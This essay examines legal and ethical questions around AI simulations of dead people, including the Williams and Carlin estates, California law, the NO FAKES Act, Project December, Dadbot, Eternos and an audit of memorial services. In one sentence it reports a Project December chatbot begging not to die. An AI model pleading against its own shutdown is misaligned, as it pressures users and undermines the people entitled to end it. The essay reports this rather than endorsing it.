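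Sora may return as a tool for professional filmmakers. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by The Information, *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to hand Sora to a startup that would develop the tool, founded by Peebles, the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The parties had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights.

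The summary does not mention the stored likenesses. Nadia recorded hers so friends could put her in short videos on OpenAI's app, and that permission should not extend to a film studio using another company's software. If OpenAI deletes the recordings as promised, the startup would have to ask her for a new recording.

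## Estates and recorded restrictions: Robin Williams, George Carlin and the NO FAKES Act

From October 2025, OpenAI let the representatives of a dead public figure keep that person out of Sora, and did not ask what the person had wanted. Robin Williams had left instructions years before realistic AI video existed, restricting the use of his likeness until 2039. George Carlin is not known to have left any, so his estate sued only as the owner of his rights. Both estates depend on state law, which has gaps that a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would partly fill.

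### What Williams's trust restricts

Williams died in California on 11 August 2014. In March 2015, The Hollywood Reporter described a trust document that had surfaced in a court dispute between his widow and his children. The document passed the rights to his name, signature, photograph and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity that his lawyers had set up. It also restricted their exploitation for 25 years after his death.

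Commentators took the restriction to rule out holograms and new films with a computer-generated Williams. The press reported its length but not its full wording, so it may well have exceptions that weren't reported. In 2023 Disney used unreleased recordings of Williams as the Genie from *Aladdin* in a short film, *Once Upon a Studio*, with the estate's permission. Those were his own performances, so he might not have objected to their use even if he wanted no imitations.

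The restriction binds the foundation because the foundation received the rights on those terms. If it licensed an AI imitation of Williams in 2030, the trustees might be able to challenge the license, as might California's attorney general, who supervises charities. The restriction does not bind a Sora user, who never agreed to it. The foundation's only rights against outsiders are those Williams passed on, which let it refuse permission and sue people who use his likeness in ways that state law forbids. The trust gives it no additional power to stop uses that state law allows.

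The rights appear to belong to the foundation, so under OpenAI's policy the foundation, not Robin Williams's daughter Zelda, would have had to ask for a block on videos of him.

Williams may have been thinking about tax as well as dignity. The US taxes large estates on the value of publicity rights, whether or not the heirs want to sell them. After Michael Jackson died, the IRS valued his name and likeness at $434 million and his estate valued them at $2,105. The US Tax Court settled on about $4 million in 2021. Heirs who owe tax on a likeness have a reason to license it. Leaving the rights to a charity and restricting their use reduces both the tax and the temptation to license them.

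California protects a celebrity's rights for 70 years after death, which in Williams's case means until 2084. His restriction runs out in 2039, and the foundation he chose to decide what happens next will then have 45 years in which it can license an AI Williams.

### The Carlin estate's lawsuit

On 9 January 2024, the podcast *Dudesy* released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up comedy imitating the voice of Carlin, who had died in 2008. The hosts, comedian Will Sasso and writer Chad Kultgen, presented the special as the work of an AI. The special opened with a notice that the voice was an impersonation.

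The executor of Carlin's estate and Main Sequence, a company that holds rights in his work, sued later that month in federal court in Los Angeles. In *Main Sequence v. Dudesy*, they alleged that the podcast had violated Carlin's right of publicity and had infringed copyright by using decades of his routines to train an AI. A spokeswoman for Sasso then told The New York Times that the AI was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the whole special. If Kultgen did write it, the allegation about training was much weaker, but the podcast had still used an imitation of Carlin's voice to perform sixty minutes of jokes he never told.

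The parties settled in April 2024. The podcasters agreed to take the special down and not to use Carlin's image, voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. Neither side disclosed whether the settlement included a payment.

Carlin's estate got nearly everything it could have wanted within three months. But the settlement binds only the people who signed it. No court ruled on whether the special was legal, and it quite possibly was under the law in January 2024.

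### California's gap, and how AB 1836 closed it

California Civil Code section 3344.1 gives a right of publicity to a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value at death or acquired it because of the death. The heirs can sue anyone who uses any of these without consent on products or in advertising for products, and can recover the same sums that section 3344 allows the living. They must first register their claim with the state, and cannot collect damages for uses before registration.

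The statute also settles who decides when heirs disagree, which OpenAI's policy did not. A person can leave the rights to anyone by contract, trust or will. If the person left no instructions, the rights pass to the family, and relatives who together hold more than half of them can act for everyone. Two of three children with equal shares could therefore license their mother's likeness over the third's objection, and the statute doesn't require any of them to consider what she would have wanted.

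The Carlin estate had two difficulties with this statute. Section 3344.1 does not count plays, books, audiovisual works and similar entertainment as products, with a few exceptions, and a comedy special is an audiovisual work. The statute also might not have covered an imitation of Carlin's voice, since Bette Midler's claim over a soundalike failed under section 3344. Her common-law claim succeeded, but in California the common-law right ends at death.

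Governor Newsom signed AB 1836 in September 2024, on the same day as AB 2602, the law on performers' contracts. Under AB 1836, anyone who produces or distributes a digital replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without the rights holder's consent is liable for at least $10,000. A voice clone counts as a replica if it is highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person's voice.

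The law exempts news, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and biographical works that do not pass the replica off as authentic footage. *Dudesy* could have claimed the satire exemption, since the special mocked American politics and culture. But the podcasters used Carlin's voice mainly to satirise things other than Carlin, which would have raised the question of whether the exemption applied.

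### Comedy III and the value of new jokes

The First Amendment can defeat a claim even where a statute has no exemption. California's test for when it does comes from *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had sold prints and T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio whose members had all died. The company that owned their rights sued, and the trial court awarded it $75,000 in profits and $150,000 in legal fees.

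The California Supreme Court upheld the award. It asked whether the likeness was one of the raw materials of the work or its "very sum and substance". An artist who adds significant creative elements, making the work more than an imitation, has a constitutional defence. If the answer is unclear, a court can ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup had drawn the Stooges skilfully but literally, and people bought the shirts because the Stooges were on them. The court contrasted him with Andy Warhol, whose portraits of celebrities also comment on celebrity.

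*Dudesy*'s best argument would have been that every joke was new. Kultgen, or an AI, had written an hour of material about events after Carlin's death, a much larger contribution than a careful drawing. The estate could have replied with *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011). The rock band had agreed to appear in a video game performing a few songs, but the game let players make the band's digital figures perform many others. A California appeals court found nothing transformative in this, because the figures were exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. An AI Carlin doing stand-up is a similar case. Although the jokes were new, the podcasters chose his voice because it would draw an audience.

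The estate probably had the stronger case on this constitutional question but the weaker one on the statute, so both sides had a reason to settle. AB 1836 has since removed most of the estate's statutory problem, so a future defendant would have to rely more heavily on the First Amendment or the exemption for satire.

### Other states

New York's 2021 statute originally covered replicas of dead performers in scripted works and live musical performances only if the replicas were likely to deceive the public. A conspicuous disclaimer was enough to avoid liability, so a notice like the one at the start of the Carlin special might have protected a producer in New York. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that strengthened the consent requirement.

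The law of the state where a person was living at death generally determines whether their estate can control the use of their likeness. Marilyn Monroe's estate had told the California tax authorities that she had been a New Yorker, which saved it money. In 2012 a federal appeals court held the estate to that statement. New York had no such right for people who died in 1962, so the estate could not claim one.

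Tennessee protects everyone's right of publicity for ten years after death. After that, the right lasts as long as somebody keeps using it commercially, and ends after two years without use. Georgia's supreme court took a very different view in 1982, in a dispute over plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. It reasoned that a person who avoided exploiting their fame in life deserves at least as much protection after death as one who exploited it.

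In a state without any such right, an executor may be unable to enforce even a strict will's restrictions against strangers. Even in California, section 3344.1 would probably not help Martin, the retired bus driver, because his likeness had no commercial value.

### The NO FAKES Act

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, want a federal right that would cover Martin too. They introduced the current version of their bill, S. 4591, in May 2026 with 14 co-sponsors. They revised it in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), and the Judiciary Committee sent the revised text to the full Senate in June. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

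The reported version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives every individual, "living or dead", the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A living person cannot sell this right or lose it to creditors in bankruptcy, but may license it. The person must sign a written licence that includes "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A licence can last at most ten years, or five for a child. A court must approve a child's licence, which ends when the child turns 18. A union agreement that addresses digital replicas can replace these rules.

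After death the right passes by will or inheritance like other property, and the heirs have more freedom than the person had. They can sell the right, which the person could not, and the ten-year limit applies only to licences granted "while the applicable individual is living". An heir's licence still needs a signature and a description of the uses, but it could cover forty years of an actor's voice even if she would never have agreed to more than ten.

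The bill does not require heirs to follow the dead person's recorded wishes. If an actress forbids AI performances in her will and her nephew licenses one anyway, the studio has a signed authorisation from the right holder and would seem safe from a claim under the bill. Her other relatives would have to sue the nephew under state inheritance law. Williams's method would work better for her, because the new owner of his rights received them with the restriction attached.

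The bill also provides no right to revoke a licence, though a licence can include one. When a licence ends, the licensee may keep using replicas it has already embodied in a recording, film or transmission, in line with the licence's terms. This is sensible for a finished film, which a studio could not reasonably be expected to destroy after ten years. It should not allow a company to keep a chatbot talking in the cloned voice, because each new reply is a new replica, though the bill could be clearer about that.

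### Who would be liable

The bill creates liability for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It also creates liability for offering the public a product or service that is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals", has little other commercial purpose, or is promoted by its seller for that use.

Under the NO FAKES Act, a website selling a George Carlin voice generator would be liable for the product itself, even if nobody could trace what its customers made. A company like Forever Voices, which reportedly kept running its version of Caryn Marjorie after she moved to another firm, would probably be liable too. The maker of a general video generator such as Sora would not be, because it did not design the tool around particular people, and the bill expressly shields general tools from liability for replicas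 their users publish.

For most online platforms, the duty begins when the right holder sends a notice identifying a video, which the platform must then remove as soon as it feasibly can. Sites that mainly carry users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the video's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. If a user generates a slightly different clip of King shoplifting, that clip is a new file, and the estate may have to send a new notice. The family would therefore still do most of the searching for misuse, as it did on Sora, but it would have a right to removal instead of only being able to ask for it.

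Defendants other than platforms would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided knowing. *Dudesy*'s creators would have had trouble denying this, since their special began by announcing that it was an impersonation. The bill also rules out a disclaimer as a defence. The minimum award would be $5,000 per work against an individual and $25,000 against a company. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

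These rules would not apply to existing deals. Where a licence covers the conduct, liability would arise only if the parties signed the licence after the bill became law, so the agreements behind Meta's celebrity voices and Fortnite's Darth Vader would continue on their original terms.

### A chatbot that only writes

The bill defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as an individual's voice or visual likeness. It must be embodied in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The word "transmission" helps the definition cover live speech, since a chatbot can talk to a user without anybody recording it.

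Ruth's chatbot produces text in Martin's manner. The bill pairs "voice" with visual likeness and doesn't list names, styles or opinions, so a court would almost certainly take the word to mean the sound of a person speaking, though someone might argue that the chatbot's messages are transmissions that capture Martin's literary voice. A simulation that only writes therefore falls outside the bill, even if it closely resembles the person and that person clearly refused it. The comments that Grammarly attributed to Julia Angwin also fall outside the bill.

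The result is odd if the aim is to protect people from having words put in their mouths. A ten-second clip of Martin's cloned voice wishing strangers a happy birthday would infringe the right, but a website where strangers could ask a text imitation of Martin for his views on his daughter's divorce would not. One reason to accept this is that writing in another person's manner is old and mostly harmless, and a federal right against it would threaten novelists and parodists. Another is that a realistic recording, unlike most text, works as evidence that the person said something.

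If Ruth's provider added Martin's voice, the chatbot would produce digital replicas. Ruth still might not infringe, because she would be listening in private and the bill concerns what people make available to the public. If she inherited the right, she could authorise the replica herself. Martin's ban on advice would be as hard to enforce as before.

### Renewal, and the cost of saying no

The right lasts for ten years after death. The holder can then extend it five years at a time, up to 70 years, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office. In each notice, the holder must state under penalty of perjury that they have made "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the two years before the current period ends.

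The bill that Coons and Blackburn introduced in May could have punished an estate for obeying a person's wish not to have their likeness used, because the estate needed to show active and authorised use to renew its rights. The amended text fixes much of this problem by counting the sale of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable as active and authorised use. An actor's estate can now refuse every AI performance for 70 years and keep renewing its rights as long as his old films are on sale.

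Williams's foundation could do this, but it would have to meet a deadline. If a later Congress passed the same text and it became law on 1 March 2027, it would take effect 180 days later, on 28 August. Williams would have been dead for more than ten years, so his initial period would already be over and the foundation would need a special registration for such cases. It would have to file within 90 days, by 26 November 2027, and show public use in the two years before the law passed. Films such as *Mrs. Doubtfire* would be enough if they were still on sale.

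The text does not specify when the first extension would then end. If the five-year periods run from the tenth anniversary of his death, the foundation would have to renew by August 2029 and again by August 2034 to keep the right until his own restriction expires in August 2039. With further renewals, the right could last until 2084. If the foundation missed the November deadline, it would seem to lose the federal right altogether.

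The NO FAKES Act would override some state claims about replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve those that existed on 2 January 2025. California's AB 1836 took effect one day earlier, so an estate would still have its claim under that law.

People who never appeared in anything for sale are in a much worse position. Suppose two schoolteachers, Asha and Beth, both die on 1 June 2030, after the law has taken effect. Asha's will forbids any public use of her voice or face, while Beth's heirs are willing to license hers.

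| Date | Asha's heirs obey her will | Beth's heirs license her voice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2030 | The ten-year right begins | The ten-year right begins |
| June 2038 to June 2040 | They have no public use to report | They put an audiobook in her cloned voice on sale and file a notice |
| 1 June 2040 | The right ends | The right continues to 1 June 2045 |
| 2045 to 2095 | Anyone can publish a replica without federal liability | They renew every five years, as long as the audiobook stays on sale |
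| 1 June 2100 | No right remains | The right reaches its 70-year limit and ends |

Beth's heirs need twelve extensions to keep the right until 2100, and a single product could qualify them for all twelve. Because Asha's heirs refused permission, they lose the power to refuse it after ten years. A singer who died on the same day, with the same ban in her will and no stronger a wish than Asha's, could keep her right for the full 70 years if her record company kept her albums available.

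Asha's heirs could keep the federal right without authorizing a replica, because the bill requires only that her voice or likeness be used. They could charge a dollar for a genuine recording of her reading a poem and file their notice. If Asha objected only to AI imitation, this would protect her with little trouble. If she wanted no public use at all, they would have to go against her wishes once to keep the right to enforce them. They would also have to know about this option by 2040. State law is unlikely to help, because Asha, like Martin, probably had no commercially valuable likeness. The people most likely to lose the federal right are therefore largely those who have no other legal protection.

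It is reasonable for these rights to lapse if nobody uses them. Otherwise, a documentary maker in 2090 might have to track down the great-grandchildren of everybody in an old photograph, most of whom would not know or care that they held any rights. Once the rights lapse, anyone can use the material, and the bill's public register would show who still claims rights. Tennessee's two-year rule serves the same purpose as the bill's use requirement.

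But commercial use is a poor measure of whether anyone still cares about a refusal. The bill could let heirs renew by filing the dead person's written refusal and a statement that they still want to uphold it. Families that had lost interest would not file, so abandoned rights would still lapse. This would also bring the register closer to the "Do not bot me" database that McVey, Harbinja and Edwards proposed. As the bill stands, the register would record who owns a right but would not have to record what the dead person wanted.

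### The free-speech objections

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Still, Complete Music Update (2026) reports that three Republicans on the committee raised free-speech concerns, including Senator Ted Cruz, who questioned whether the text protected parody well enough.

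On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. He worried that the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, and told Blackburn he was happy to work with her on it.

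Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and would help against scams that are already illegal offline. Coons pointed to the hearings and committee work behind it and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". In Raw Story's account, neither senator addressed where satire ends.

The bill exempts replicas used "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire ...". A video in which Senator Hale declares war on potholes should qualify. The bill also exempts news reports, fleeting uses and most documentary or biographical works, though none of these exemptions covers sexually explicit material. According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the 2026 version added an exclusion for nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions.

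The effect of the NO FAKES Act's exception for satire depends on how courts read the word. If it covers any satirical work, a comedian could clone Carlin's voice to mock today's politicians, and his estate would have no claim, even though the imitation would be very like the one it sued over. A narrower reading, limited to works that mock the person whose voice they borrow, would protect the estate but might not protect an Onion video that uses a cloned newsreader to ridicule Congress. Cruz's objection conflicts with the Carlin estate's interests here, and the sponsors have left the choice to judges.

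*Tell Congress* (2026), a post on Deeplinks, the blog of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that the bill would add a new layer of internet censorship. It describes the right as covering a person's look, voice and "general style", but it is wrong about style, which the definition does not mention. Its objection about censorship is stronger. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) says the bill would require platforms to take down unlicensed deepfakes. A platform that receives a notice risks large damages if it wrongly leaves a video up, and much less if it wrongly removes one.

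Suppose Hale's staff send a notice against the potholes video two weeks before an election. The comedian who made it can contest the removal, but must sign a counter-notice in front of a notary and agree that a federal court may hear the case. The platform can then restore the video, but only after at least 14 days, when people will already have voted. Hale's staff would owe $25,000 or more if they had knowingly misrepresented the video or failed to consider in good faith whether the satire exemption applied. That might deter a careful office, but staff who sincerely thought the joke wasn't satire would owe nothing.

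The foundation also worries about the performers whom the bill is supposed to protect. Complete Music Update explains that performers can license their voice or likeness to a studio or record label, and that the foundation considers the bill's limits on such deals too weak. The ten-year cap prevents the worst contracts, but a label can still ask for a new licence every ten years as a condition of continuing to work with the performer. The bill also lets a company with an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services sue over replicas of that artist, so a singer who is happy to let fans clone her voice might first need to check that her label agrees.

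## Simulations of dead relatives: Project December, Dadbot and Eternos

The NO FAKES Act would not have covered the best-known simulation of a dead loved one, because it produced only text. In autumn 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a freelance writer in Canada, exchanged messages with a chatbot that imitated his fiancée, Jessica Pereira. She had died eight years earlier, and nobody has reported her expressing any wishes about being simulated. John Vlahos and Michael Bommer, by contrast, helped build simulations of themselves when they knew they were dying. Few people will give better consent than they did, but it still left several of the questions in Barbeau's case unanswered.

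### Joshua Barbeau and Project December

Barbeau used Project December, a website where people could talk to artificial characters or write their own. Its creator, the game designer Jason Rohrer, told the podcast DevNews that users made a character by writing a short introductory paragraph and one sample of how the character spoke. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 then predicted, one reply at a time, how a conversation that began this way would continue. The process Rohrer described had no step for checking whether the character was a real person. Several users made simulations of Rohrer himself.

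After practising on other characters, Barbeau described Jessica in a paragraph and added a line or two in her texting style. Rohrer advised users against supplying more, because a long sample produced a character who monologued and ignored the user. A good character therefore contained very little of the person. When Barbeau asked the simulated Jessica where she was, she seemed confused and said she was everywhere and nowhere at once, a description of being dead that the model can't have drawn from the real Jessica's old messages.

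Barbeau could at least judge whether the replies sounded like Jessica. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) accept that a partner may be the best judge of a likeness, but point out that this does not settle whether he may create new statements in her name. They found no public record of permission from Jessica. They also found no formal objection from her family, but they do not treat that as consent.

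The audience also grew after Barbeau posted part of the conversation on a Reddit forum for Project December users. Rohrer told a journalist about it, and the San Francisco Chronicle ran a long article in July 2021. Other outlets then retold the story, including the Independent in *Grieving boyfriend uses chatbot to emulate dead girlfriend’s texts*. Even if Jessica had been happy for Barbeau to simulate her in private, she might not have wanted newspaper readers to see the conversation.

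Rohrer limited how long each character lasted to cover OpenAI's charges, though he came to like the limit's emotional effect. A user paid $5 for 1,000 credits, and a character costing 100 credits gave about 16 replies on GPT-3 before it broke down and "died". A new copy had no memory of the earlier conversation. IFLScience mentions a user whose chatbot begged not to die.

### How OpenAI ended the service's access

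After the Chronicle article brought Project December a surge of attention, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI replied within days that it was worried about customers training chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. It told him to dilute the project or shut it down. It also required him to install an automated tool to monitor conversations, and he refused. On 1 September 2021 he announced that OpenAI was cutting him off. He ran the site's main character on weaker models for a while and then shut it down. Spitale and Germani report that Project December has since returned with its own models and again charges a small fee to simulate the dead.

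OpenAI overrode Rohrer and all his users at once by withdrawing the model, so it did not have to win an argument about Barbeau's chatbot or any other.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI cut Rohrer off. Spitale and Germani say that OpenAI objected to chatbots that mimic real people without their explicit consent. Rohrer told DevNews that OpenAI feared a chatbot might encourage a user to commit suicide or tell someone how to vote. According to an unsigned and undated answer on OpenAI's community forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, open-ended chatbots are not allowed because people might become attached to them, misuse them or rely on them for medical or legal advice. This fits Rohrer's version, but it is weak evidence because it may not be the rule OpenAI applied to him. OpenAI did not answer questions from The Register, the news site that first reported the dispute, so most of the story comes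 from Rohrer.

OpenAI's likelier motive seems to be protecting users, though its emails would be much better evidence than what I have here if they became public.

None of the terms that Rohrer or Futurism describes involved consulting the family of the person imitated. If their accounts are right, Jessica's wishes played no part in OpenAI's decision, and it would have cut off the service even if she had left a letter asking Barbeau to simulate her.

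Rohrer argued that adults could choose to talk to an AI for their own purposes, and called it "the most private conversation you can have". He found OpenAI's fears laughable, but the one about suicide looks more serious now that families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Still, monitoring would also have reduced the privacy of the dead, because more strangers might have read what Barbeau wrote about Jessica. Rohrer's wife had thought of simulating dead relatives a month before he heard about Barbeau, but kept the idea from him because she thought that selling it would exploit people's grief.

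### Dadbot and Eternos

After John Vlahos was diagnosed with a terminal illness, his son James, a journalist, recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with him. James used the transcripts, roughly 200 pages, to build Dadbot, a program that matched what a user typed to replies James had prepared. The replies included his father's stories, jokes and songs, as well as some edited recordings.

Dadbot sometimes had no suitable reply, or gave an awkward one. Shi and DiFranzo see this as an advantage, because a missing reply showed that John had left no answer, whereas GPT-3 would have made one up. The same design would suit Martin, the bus driver whose will allowed stories and forbade advice. A chatbot that can only choose among his recorded stories can't compose an opinion on the sale of his house, however often Ruth asks.

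Bommer, who had terminal cancer, worked with Eternos, a startup whose chief executive was a former colleague. To copy a voice, the company has the customer record 300 phrases, such as "I love you" and "the door is open", which a two-day computing process turns into a synthetic voice (Fortune, 2024). Bommer also answered questions about his life and views. His simulation composes new replies using Eternos's own model and models from Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Bommer has since died, and the simulation can now tell stories and hold conversations in his place, according to DW.

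### What their participation settled

Both men clearly agreed to a simulation and supplied material for it. The public record is much thinner on what should happen afterwards.

| Question | Dadbot | Eternos |
|---|---|---|
| Content | John supplied stories and recordings, and James arranged them | Bommer supplied recordings and answers, and the models compose new replies |
| Audience | Mostly private, with James controlling access | Private family access, according to Eternos |
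| Later changes to the model | No known instructions | No known instructions |
| Control after death | James, in practice | Bommer's wife, according to a German newspaper |
| Deletion | No known procedure | His wife may decide, according to the same newspaper |

John knew the stories that Dadbot would tell, whereas Bommer could know only how Eternos would produce its replies. He accepted that it would say things he had never said. That is a valid choice, but it requires more trust, particularly because the method can change. Any of the outside companies could replace its model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with Project December. Bommer's family might then hear the same voice give noticeably different answers.

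Bommer could not have judged models that did not yet exist, but he could have left a rule for them, such as requiring his wife to try and approve each replacement, or having the simulation fall back on his recordings. There is no public sign that he did either.

According to the newspaper report that Shi and DiFranzo cite, Bommer's wife could end the simulation without Eternos agreeing that something had gone wrong. Nobody has published a test of whether deletion works. It is also unclear whether she could add material, let strangers talk to the simulation or leave it to someone else. If the simulation is her property, it might eventually pass to people who never met Bommer.

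A simulation hosted on a company's servers also depends on the company to keep it running. StoryFile, which sells interactive video interviews, filed for bankruptcy protection owing about $4.5 million. Its chief executive told the Associated Press that the company was building a fail-safe system to give families access to their materials if it closed. James Vlahos turned his idea into a company, HereAfter AI, whose app appears to have been offline since August 2026. When a service closes, a family with its own copies of the interviews still has those, but may lose the software that answers questions.

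### Data donor, data recipient and service interactant

Bommer welcomed his simulation, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it after his death. In 2024, two Cambridge researchers, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, proposed terms that help describe this difference. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the simulation. The data recipient holds that data after the donor dies, and the service interactant talks to the simulation.

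Barbeau was both the data recipient and the interactant, and the donor had no say. Martin has at least two data recipients, because Ruth and the cousin with ten years of texts on his phone both have his messages. If Ruth lets her children use the chatbot, they become interactants without having chosen anything.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want mutual consent, meaning that the donor agreed to the simulation and the interactant agrees to use it. One of their invented cases shows why the donor's agreement is not enough. An elderly father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a simulation of himself. After he dies, one of his children receives a stream of unwanted messages from it. Another child talks to it, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about wanting to stop. The children can't cancel the subscription because the contract was their father's.

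The father's recorded wish is clear, but following it hurts the people he meant to comfort. Martin's ban on advice is easier to defend because, although it denies Ruth something she wants from the chatbot, it does not force her to talk to it. Spitale and Germani describe a harsher example of unwilling contact, in which a survivor of domestic abuse comes across a simulation of the abuser.

According to Spitale and Germani, the Cambridge researchers would accept permission from next of kin as a minimum if the donor had left none. That might not have helped Barbeau, who had Jessica's messages and wanted to talk to her. They were engaged but not married, so the decision could well have fallen to her parents.

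### An audit of 93 systems

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much of this a person could find out before uploading anything, or without being a customer. They searched the web, app stores, product directories and academic papers for services that preserve or simulate the dead, and for tools that could give such a service a voice or personality. They completed their final check on 30 April 2026 and found 93 systems. Of these, 53 concerned dead people, 17 concerned dead pets, and 23 were adjacent tools, such as platforms for building a persona of a living person.

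One primary coder then read each system's public pages, including its terms, privacy policy, help pages and prices, and recorded what they disclosed. The study calls information "thin" if it was absent, ambiguous or generic, or if people had to ask the provider for it.

| Thin public information on | All systems (93) | Dead people (53) | Pets (17) | Adjacent tools (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented or had authority | 82 | 51 | 17 | 14 |
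| How to object or get redress | 82 | 49 | 15 | 18 |
| How to delete or export material | 77 | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| Sources of what the system produces | 44 | 19 | 6 | 19 |

Information on whether a system establishes that the person took part or agreed was thin in 65 cases, of which 53 relied on the uploader's word and 12 were unclear. The study's figure for consent is 82 because it also counts systems that do not explain what happens if relatives disagree. A service whose customers all record themselves, as Bommer did, could therefore still be counted as having thin information on consent.

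Of the 53 systems for dead people, 51 were weak on consent or authority. These included all 24 static memorials, which display photographs and text but do not converse. The other 27 must therefore have been among the remaining 29 systems, so the problem is evidently not confined to static memorials.

Relatives who object would find little guidance on how to complain. Fifty-two systems offered only a general reporting process, 12 gave only an email address, and 18 listed no contact or process. The other 11 described a clearer procedure for impersonation or takedown. Only 15 systems gave departing customers a clear way to export what they had uploaded.

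All of this comes from public pages. Shi and DiFranzo opened no accounts, sent no deletion requests and interviewed no providers, so a company that publishes little detail may still handle complaints well. They argue that a brother or an ex-wife without an account can rely only on the public pages. That seems right for objections, but less so for deletion, which mostly matters to customers, who can see more after signing up.

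The counts also depend on one person's coding. A second coder might have drawn the line for "thin" elsewhere, and the study does not measure how often two coders would agree. Removing the 20 systems with the least reliable records left 64 of 73 thin on consent, almost the same share as before, but the same person had coded those 73. The search also relied mainly on English terms, so the study provides little evidence about markets such as South Korea, where Kim (2026), in *AI “grief videos” turn mourning into a $390 service in South Korea*, reports on companies selling videos of dead relatives.

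### Relational authority

Shi and DiFranzo propose "relational authority" in place of permission fixed at the time of upload. Under this idea, the authority to make someone speak is spread across people, records, providers and audiences, and changes as the simulation changes. A provider should therefore be able to show at any point who authorised the simulation, on what basis, and whether that basis still covers what the simulation is doing.

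Suppose Ruth's brother, Paul, finds that her chatbot draws on letters between him and Martin. Even though Paul has no account with the provider, this approach would give him what Shi and DiFranzo call affected-party standing. The provider would have to accept his objection, preserve the disputed material, tell him what authority Ruth relied on and explain its decision. It might remove his letters and leave the rest. No one, including Paul, would get an automatic veto.

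The same people would have more claims if Ruth published recordings of the chatbot, because the audience would then include people who never chose to hear it. Shi and DiFranzo illustrate this with videos that strangers made of Qiao Renliang, a dead Chinese singer whose father wanted them taken down.

Shi and DiFranzo would require a provider to keep a record of authority before the chatbot said anything. The record would identify the creator's role, whether the dead person took part, and what right or relationship supports the upload. This is the most useful part for Martin, because a provider could add his terms to the record, and the system would finally include his ban on advice. Shi and DiFranzo also want the interface to distinguish what a person recorded from what a model inferred, so Ruth could see when an answer was not really her father's.

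Relational authority is much less help in deciding which relative should prevail. If Paul cites the will and Ruth replies that her father would have made an exception for her, the provider has to hear them both, but the concept does not rank the father's written instructions above his daughter's sense of what he would have wanted. It may also conflict with a person's outright refusal to be simulated. Preserving disputed material makes sense when relatives disagree about a photograph, but someone who refused simulation would probably not want the provider to keep a copy of the simulation while considering the complaint.

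### Refusals recorded in wills

Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey start from the dead person's wishes and want a refusal under their "Do not bot me" clause to be enforceable. The database they also proposed would work only if providers searched it before creating a simulation. Most of the systems in the audit currently either take the uploader's word or leave the matter unclear. A service that simulates dead people could fairly easily ask for a full name and dates of birth and death, look for a match and stop if it found one. It would need a way to distinguish people with the same name, and proof that people had registered their own refusals.

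A register would be harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Barbeau needed only a paragraph and a sample message, and someone using an ordinary chatbot today could write much the same thing without giving a surname, so the provider would have nothing to look up. A register would therefore mainly restrict companies that sell simulations of the dead, and would do very little to restrict a mourner using a general model and old texts.

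It would also treat silence as permission. Jessica Pereira died in 2012, before anyone had reason to write such a clause, so her name would not be on the list. Requiring everyone's prior consent would avoid that problem but forbid simulations of nearly everyone who has already died. A reasonable compromise would let close survivors make a private simulation if the person had not refused, but require recorded permission before anyone published it or sold access to it. That would have allowed Barbeau's conversations, but probably not the publication of the transcript.

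### Data protection after death

A living person in the EU could use data protection law to fight an unwanted simulation, for example by asking a company to erase her messages. The GDPR does not cover the dead, but recital 27 lets each member state make its own rules for them. One reason for excluding the dead is that somebody has to exercise rights such as access and objection. Another is that inheritance law, which determines who could act for the dead, is largely national.

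The dead get some indirect protection because messages usually concern more than one person. Martin's letters to Paul may contain Paul's personal data, so Paul could ask a commercial provider in the EU to erase those parts. He would be protecting his own privacy, and Martin's executor could not make the same request for Martin. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, which would probably cover a simulation that Ruth built and ran on her own computer.

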